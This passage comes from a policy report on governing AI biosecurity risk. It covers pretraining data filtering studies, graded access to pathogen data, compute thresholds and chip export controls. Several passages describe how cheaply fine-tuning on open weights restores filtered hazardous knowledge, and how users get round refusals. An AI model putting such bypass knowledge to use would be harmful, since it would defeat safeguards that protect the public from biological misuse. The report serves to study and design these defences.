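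The rest went to a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish documents on hazardous topics from ordinary biology lessons. It estimated the probability that each document was hazardous, and the filter removed those above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

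A low threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. Filtering by keywords alone is even less precise. In the data for the last part of pretraining, the keyword list flagged 9.4 per cent of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of them, leaving 5 per cent to remove.

A whole document can also be too large a unit to filter. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English pages, but it learned some French from phrases scattered through them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" means one thing in a medical paper and another in a computer manual. In one version, the model still receives a flagged token as context but is not trained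 to predict it. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaces the token.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering tokens with filtering documents, at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

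### What the models lost and what they kept

Researchers judge a filter by testing the model on the removed subject and on subjects it should still know. A perfect filter would lower the model's score on the removed subject to the level of random guessing and leave its other scores unchanged. The most informative of the other subjects is usually the one closest to the removed subject, such as general biology when the filter targets virology.

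These studies do not test whether a model can help make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, the model rated each possible answer separately and could not compare them.

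The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first test and no better than chance on the second. They showed no noticeable loss in everyday reasoning or on the 53 MMLU exam subjects furthest from the filtered material. This is strong evidence that a filter can remove factual knowledge selectively, though the models were much weaker than commercial ones of the same size.

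O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the removed subject, hoping to make the removal more durable. This often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that even wrong text exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses.

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content from the training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. When asked about dry lips, one filtered model answered fluently that they could be a symptom of cancer.

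One objection to filtering is that a model needs to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions, and the objection held for only some filters. The model trained with the stricter form of token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

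Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text could make models easier to provoke into toxic answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can become rude or compliant without learning this from any specific source. A rule requiring filtering would therefore work better for virology than for hate speech.

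### Larger models lose more

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained on filtered tokens. To match a model trained on filtered documents, it needed about 1/30.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in protein language models. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in missing ones. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on a public protein database, some on all the data and others with viral proteins removed.

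One test had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The table shows how much the correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
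| Viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained almost as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation on viral proteins by 0.124.

The broadest filter removed 4.8 per cent of the database, including close relatives of viral proteins. Another filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent of the database. In models with 650 million parameters, this narrower filter impaired the prediction of viral sequences nearly two thirds as much as the broadest one. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict as little data as possible.

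However, the averages hide large differences between viruses. Most of the measured loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost no loss on the mutation test. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

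### What it costs to undo a filter

A safeguard's durability matters most when the developer has published the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with safeguards that developers add after pretraining, and found that it withstood tampering more than ten times as long as the best of them. This fits the poor record of unlearning.

Filtering is still cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering of O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100. Restoring the lost performance in their own largest protein model cost between $47 and $79. By a standard approximation, this took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train the model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

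These figures cover only computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect that the expertise and material for a language model could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter some people. But a filter alone does not make an open model safe against a determined group with a modest budget.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has less reason to worry about tampering. Filtering the training data is useful to it mainly because users sometimes get round refusals, and a model cannot reveal a fact it never learned.

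### What developers leave out today

Developers of biological models already filter their training data voluntarily. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

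Developers of general-purpose models say less about what they remove. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier companies use some basic filtering for safety. OpenAI, for instance, said it had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method or with what effect. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the filtering is.

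This secrecy matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's parameters, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). That justification is weak on its own because undoing a filter takes few resources, at least for models the size of those in the experiments.

### Which laws could require a filter

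Copyright law applies to material based on who owns it, and privacy law based on whom it describes, so neither gives a regulator the power to order dangerous material removed from training data. Even the US rule on bulk sensitive data, which covers human genomes, does not cover viral ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones. The voluntary code of practice gives filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, but developers can choose others. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes how much discretion developers have in evaluating and documenting these risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

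The Act also lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. The Commission could plausibly use this power to require a developer to filter the training data for its next model. But a specialised protein model probably does not count as general-purpose, so the Act's duties may not cover the models that work most directly with viral data.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. The Belfer Center's August 2026 report, *Deterrence by Resilience*, notes that Congress has not passed any safety requirements for AI models or the biological risks they pose. It describes four biosecurity bills: two would have officials assess the risks from AI, one would require a national strategy, and one would make DNA manufacturers screen their orders and customers. None of them would require a developer to filter its training data. An executive order of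 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release, but the review covers only cybersecurity.

Few proposals explicitly call for mandatory filtering. Hausenloy and colleagues made one in 2024, as part of a wider data governance programme. A legislature that required filtering would have to define the dangerous subject precisely enough for a classifier to apply the definition, without publishing a guide to what is dangerous. It would also need inspectors with access to the training data, because they could not tell from a summary of sources whether a filter had worked. Most proposals from 2026 would instead control hazardous data before any developer gets it.

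### How an access agreement works

Some scientific databases are open only to people who accept certain conditions. GISAID, a large database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not share the data with anyone who hasn't registered. These terms mainly protect the scientists who share their work, but the same kind of agreement can restrict access to dangerous data, regardless of who owns it.

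Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to train a model on a laboratory's unpublished measurements of a virus. The researcher applies for access to the database that holds them, giving proof of identity, an employer's name and a description of the project. A committee checks whether the project serves a permitted purpose. If it does, the researcher and the employer sign a data access agreement, which limits use of the data to that project and forbids harmful uses.

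Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, recommend keeping the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which researchers bring their code instead of receiving a copy of the data. Staff would check the results before anything leaves. The parameters of any model trained on highly hazardous data would also have to stay inside. Health researchers in England and the United States already analyse patient records this way, though they don't do very large training runs in these environments.

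Like any contract, the agreement does not bind a stranger who obtains a leaked copy. A secure environment makes leaks less likely, and hidden markers in the data may help to trace them. The database's operators can also cut off anyone who breaks the terms, which is a serious threat to a scientist who needs the data for years.

Existing committees have also had problems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, uses committees of its own employees to screen requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions can take months, that scientists have called some refusals arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Researchers would have good reason to avoid a safety rule run the same way.

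Agreements also vary between databases. Judd (2026) proposes a single agreement for biological data to replace them, and a shared system through which researchers could access separate collections. That would help a small laboratory that now has to negotiate with each database.

### Graded access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, so that restrictions increase with the danger of what a model could learn.

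| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything not listed below, which covers most biology | none, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and avoid detection | proof of identity |
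| 3 | how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | what makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | advance screening and the strictest security |

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these levels into precise rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind companies as well as universities, unlike many American safety policies, which cover only institutions that accept federal research money. If Congress did not act quickly, NIH could start with the scientists it funds.

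Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing some biological data the way sensitive health records are governed. The proposal covers only new data, and the article also reports that nobody can recall data once they are on the open web. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, argues that trying to remove published data would probably fail and could harm public health. Yassif thinks managed access can still work because most of the data needed for future biological models do not yet exist.

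That argument is persuasive for large experimental datasets, which are expensive to produce and start out in a few laboratories. It is weaker for the textbooks and published papers that language models learn from, where the only option left is for developers to filter the data. The two measures can support each other, because a filter offers little protection if anyone can easily get the data it removed. Maiwald and colleagues also conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to data or models.

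NTI has also proposed controlling access to the models. Its January 2026 framework, described in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), would sort biological AI tools by risk and require stronger checks on users of the riskier ones. This would cover models already trained on public data, if their developers have not published the parameters.

### Search, inference and lost research

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data could answer well when given the relevant summary. An AI system that searches the web could find such papers itself. A person could find them too, so the extra danger depends on how much the model helps people understand and combine them. A safeguard added after pretraining made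 the models worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

A model may also infer the removed knowledge from the data that remains. The filtered protein models had trained on no viral proteins, but larger versions were still somewhat better at predicting viral mutations than smaller ones. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability, and acknowledge that their levels would need revision if models generalise well from less sensitive data. Some models already use genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels protect.

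The protein study gives some support to the assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that knowledge of one family does not easily replace data on another. Models that reason through a problem in many steps might fill such gaps better, but none of the three filtering studies tested one.

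Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who defend against disease. Predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity could help someone design a worse virus, but it also helps vaccine developers prepare for the next variant. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Approved laboratories would keep access to the knowledge, but the complete model would need strong protection against theft and misuse.

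Restrictions on data can do similar harm, especially in an outbreak, when scientists who have never worked together need the same data within days. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exemption would have to take effect almost immediately to be useful, and the data it released on a dangerous pathogen could not be withdrawn afterwards.

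## Rules on data and rules on computing power compared

A laboratory can control its unpublished measurements of a virus because few other people have a copy. Supporters of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs, make a similar argument about chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced chips have four properties that make them easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models.

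### Chips and data on the same four tests

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to supply them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can calculate the number of operations from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. They also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

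Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer computing power towards beneficial uses and enforce limits. They discuss options including an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies, and hardware that lets a risky training run start only if several parties agree. The 19 authors, some of them at OpenAI, disagree about which of these would be wise. They warn that careless rules could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

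Hausenloy and colleagues accept that data are much harder to control than computing power. One developer's use of a text does not reduce what is available to others, people can copy the text at almost no cost, and models can increasingly generate substitutes. The table applies the four tests to chips and to two kinds of data.

| Test | Advanced AI chips | Public web text | Unpublished laboratory or patient data |
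|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | yes, in large clusters | hardly, since it fits on ordinary drives | hardly, once a copy has left the holder |
| Excludable | yes, before the sale | no, since free copies already exist | yes, until a copy leaks |
| Quantifiable | yes, in operations | only roughly, since token counts say little about usefulness | partly, in patients, genomes or experiments |
| Few suppliers | yes | no, there are millions of sites | often |

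Unpublished data are much easier to control than web text, so the most promising data controls apply before publication. But restricting chips still has one advantage over restricting even scarce data, because a developer with enough chips can generate synthetic text or train a model by trial and error, but one without enough chips can't make them from text.

Hausenloy and colleagues still think data rules are worth having, because a limit on computing power cannot single out a dangerous subject. A chip does the same arithmetic on poems as on papers about viruses. They propose five measures in three phases, each aimed at a property that makes data hard to govern.

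| Phase | Measure | Who acts | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hidden markers in dangerous documents, registered with a regulator | authors and publishers mark, developers exclude | data are easy to copy |
| 2 | reports on datasets to an outside evaluator | developers and data vendors | it is hard to keep people from using data |
| 2 | identity checks on customers | data vendors | people can trade data secretly |
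| 3 | filters for harmful content | developers | attackers can plant malicious text |
| 3 | security for datasets and for programs that generate synthetic data | developers and data vendors | a thief can use data without depriving the owner |

The order of the phases makes sense, because markers are cheap and regulators would move to the third phase only if the first two proved insufficient. However, anyone who stole a register of markers could use it to find the dangerous documents. The plan also depends on international cooperation. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer outside the system could generate dangerous synthetic data and pass it on to others.

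### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model or its developer. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some American states have since used the same number in their laws, while the European Union set its threshold ten times lower.

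| Law | Threshold | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | any | notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large companies also publish a safety framework |
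| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | above $500 million in annual revenue | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

These laws use the amount of computing power to determine which developers must test, report and plan, but none of them limits how much a developer may use. Copyright law, by contrast, can apply to a company as small as Ross.

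The European threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than its status as a presumption suggests, because the Commission lacks the staff to evaluate every general-purpose model and needs a simple cutoff.

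### What 10^26 operations can train

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose scaling law appeared earlier, found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If N is the number of parameters, the sum is:

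compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations would produce a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters and use about 18 trillion tokens. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would produce one with about 0.29 trillion parameters and use about 5.8 trillion tokens. Ten times as much compute therefore needs only about three times as much text. Hausenloy and colleagues write that data needs grow roughly in proportion to compute, which overstates how quickly a developer would run short of text.

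These thresholds stay fixed while developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take about a sixth as many operations a year from now.

| Time | Operations needed for the same ability | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
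|---|---|---|---|
| now | 10^26 | yes | exactly at the threshold |
| after one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| after two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | no | no |

After about 15 months, a developer could therefore match the original model without reaching the European threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by six every year.

This example may overstate how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. An improvement that makes a run of 10^26 operations several times more efficient may help a run of 3 × 10^24 much less.

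Efficiency also helps the developers that remain above the threshold. After two years of such progress, a run of 10^26 operations could produce a model that would previously have taken 3.6 × 10^27. A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the most advanced models while missing later ones that reach a dangerous ability with less computing power. It is a reasonable way to warn regulators early about a new danger, but it does little to stop the danger from spreading.

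### What developers revealed in 2026

Some models were already below both thresholds in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

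The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. A developer can count its own operations, but outsiders without access to its records had to guess, and their guesses were too high. Most large developers keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. A compute threshold therefore depends on honest reporting or inspection, as rules on training data do. However, an inspector can at least check a compute figure against the number of chips a company owns.

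In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that smaller, unmonitored clusters would undermine international agreements based on monitoring large ones if they could train frontier models. backslashN also noted that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26. The statement shows that the threshold misses some very capable models, but not that anyone can build the most capable ones cheaply.

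The growth of post-training is part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced by 14 points per year once the first reasoning models had appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without such reasoning.

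Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the company's index scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text about equally well after pretraining.

| Model | Anthropic's index of abilities |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, which could explain a small gap but probably not all of a 12-point one.

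Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would become less effective if progress came from other sources. Caputo was right about post-training, but less so about pretraining possibly reaching its limits. According to Radar Digital, the research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did between 2022 and 2025.

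Post-training weakens rules on data more than rules on computing power, because training on automatically graded tasks uses little of other people's text but still requires chips. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data towards the Act's threshold, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither counts the computation a finished model uses to reason through a user's question, even though this can also improve the answer.

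### Export controls on chips

Export controls use computing power to control AI more directly than thresholds do, because they restrict who may buy chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the restricted version, and the government restricted the H800 too in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Its founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the restrictions on chips, not a lack of money.

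Smugglers have bypassed the controls on a large scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their central estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres outside China.

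The wide range of the estimate shows that single chips are hard to trace after a sale, even if a large data centre is easy to see. Evading the rule on chips still costs much more than evading a rule on data. At an assumed $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, and a smuggler has to obtain each one. Anthropic downloaded seven million pirated books for little more than the cost of storage and an internet connection.

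Controls also encourage the targeted country to make its own chips, a risk that Sastry and colleagues list along with smuggling and other evasion. In 2025 Huawei reported training a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. This shows that Chinese hardware can train a very large model, but not that China can make enough chips to replace those it cannot buy. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without stopping them from building strong models.

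American policy has also been unstable. In April 2025 the government required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed course in July and then agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The government was thus willing to permit sales it had restricted in exchange for money, much as copyright disputes often end in a payment.

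### The case for data and context

Some critics think governments should not use computing power as the main basis for rules. Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that a small model with the right data can match a much larger one. In their comparison, UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of marking out objects in images, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

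Their other examples concern efficiency. In less than a year, researchers raised the accuracy of a family of image classifiers from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent while cutting the number of operations by 42 per cent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Counts this small must be for classifying an image, not training the model. They support the claim that computing needs fall, but are weak evidence of how fast training compute falls.

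Gupta and colleagues also note that official definitions differ. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train and Gemini 1.5 about 5 × 10^25, so both exceeded the European threshold but not the American one. Laws that refer to "large" amounts of data do not define "large". Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider the size and content of datasets, including information that a model receives from users or search tools after training.

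The comparison between the image models shows that a specialised model can beat a general-purpose one at a single task, but not that a small model could do the many different things that make a general-purpose model worrying, such as planning an attack, writing the software for it and adapting when something fails. Advocates of compute thresholds can therefore accept the result and still use thresholds for general-purpose models. This defence doesn't cover specialised biology models, whose dangerous abilities depend on particular data and may require little computation, a gap that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

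*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) puts more weight on how people use a model. In its analogy, inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 miles per hour are more dangerous than careful drivers taking large, more powerful pickup trucks through a city at 10. Similarly, a modest model trained on records from North American hospitals could give bad advice in a rural African clinic, although no compute threshold would cover the model.

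One proposal is for ratings, like the age ratings on video games, based on what a developer discloses about its training data. A rating would show which uses the data is suitable for, and could expire sooner in fields where information goes out of date quickly. An industry body or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, could issue the ratings.

A rating for intended use would help a hospital choose a chatbot, which compute thresholds can't do. But it offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack can ignore a label that recommends the model for accounting. A developer also can't control how a model is used once its parameters have been published or stolen. These dangers have to be assessed before release, when nobody knows every later use.

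Frazier and Reddie also worry that compute thresholds push companies towards efficient but less transparent models, or towards countries with weaker rules. The first effect is probably small, since every developer already wants to save computation. The second is less of a problem in Europe, where the threshold applies to any model on sale there.

### Rules for companies instead of single models

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, a test based on models' abilities may eventually be better, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

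The investor David Sacks objected in October to a bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argued that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is realistic if the threshold is the only test. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model. At the rental price assumed earlier, that would have cost about $62 million, while 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million, which many start-ups could raise. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of these start-ups.

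That exemption is risky because a small company can also train a dangerous model. The exemption is easier to justify for duties such as publishing regular risk reports than for basic precautions such as keeping hazardous data secure.

A larger change would be to count all the computing power a company uses. A single final training run leaves out the many experiments that taught the company how to do it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour and on compute for experiments:

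progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the compute for experiments, with the same researchers, would speed up progress by about 37 per cent. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing more of the work. Tadepalli argues that the company also increased its research compute, which lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under half and strengthens the case for restricting that compute. The exact shares depend on a simple formula, but the point is sound because an idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone tests it.

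This partly answers the argument from efficiency. If better algorithms come from experiments on chips, a government could slow algorithmic progress by limiting those experiments, even though it can't control ideas. Such limits would not stop a small developer from using algorithms that others have already published, since it wouldn't need to repeat the experiments.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chips, hours and purpose of every job they run. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of compute it used to improve abilities from 66 to 20 per cent and use 51 per cent to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute and let outside evaluators check.

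The company writes the log itself, so it might label an experiment as safety research when the result would also improve the next model. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Such a system suits a handful of large companies that have agreed to inspection, but it would not reveal a secret project elsewhere.

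OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which reflects data, algorithms and compute together. Companies would stop at an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could obey the limit and still make its models more capable in post-training, so Kaplan prefers to combine several measures.

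### Private lawsuits and public controls

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations on data that includes the German publisher's virology textbook. The publisher probably can't sue until the model is on sale, and it may never learn of the copying. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, and that deadline can fall before training ends. If the developer needs an export licence for its chips, a government can refuse the licence before training begins.

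*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when lawsuits work better and when rules set in advance do. Lawsuits work well when the people taking a risk understand it better than officials do, because the prospect of paying damages leads them to take sensible precautions. Rules set in advance work better when the harm could exceed what whoever caused it can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is widespread or hard to trace.

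Copyright disputes mostly involve limited losses, such as an author's loss when a developer copies a book, and the largest developers can pay for them. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no company could compensate everyone affected. This is a strong reason to prefer public rules for catastrophic risks, and Sastry and colleagues recommend controls on compute only for dangers that justify acting in advance.

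One practical advantage of private lawsuits is that no single official can end them all. A new president revoked the 2023 executive order in a day, but The New York Times has continued its case under him even though the government supports OpenAI's fair use defence. Thousands of owners can sue in different courts, while a country usually has one authority for chip exports. But each owner can settle, and then the public has no say in what the developer does next.

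Under public controls, an official who decides who may train a large model could favour political allies or protect established companies. A court at least needs a claimant, a legal wrong and evidence from both sides before it can rule. Anthropic's framework suggests limiting officials' power by making the agency go to court for most remedies and letting it act only on specified violations.

The division has exceptions. European privacy regulators are public bodies, and the American rule on bulk personal data blocks some transfers in advance. California's compute threshold mostly leads to reports, and to fines after a violation.

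### Combining the two

The revoked executive order contained the clearest example of a rule based on both data and compute. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. The genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula above, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 20 times the biological threshold but well below the general thresholds in Europe and California.

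A lower threshold for sensitive data addresses the best argument of Gupta and colleagues without burdening most small developers. The rule must still define biological data and specify how much of it a training set may contain. The word "primarily" would have excluded a general chatbot trained on many biology papers among trillions of other words.

The European Union combines the two more loosely. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model that can generate text, images or video as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Even SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, exceeds the threshold at about 2 × 10^23 operations. This threshold only determines who must disclose, and the disclosure reveals little about dangerous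 content.

Hausenloy and colleagues would require much more detail, but from fewer developers. Developers above a computing-power threshold would report the size, sources, composition and filtering of their datasets to a government auditor through a secure system. The auditor could search these datasets for hazardous papers. Frazier and Reddie reject computing power as the main basis for regulation, but they also accept it as a trigger for closer scrutiny of data.

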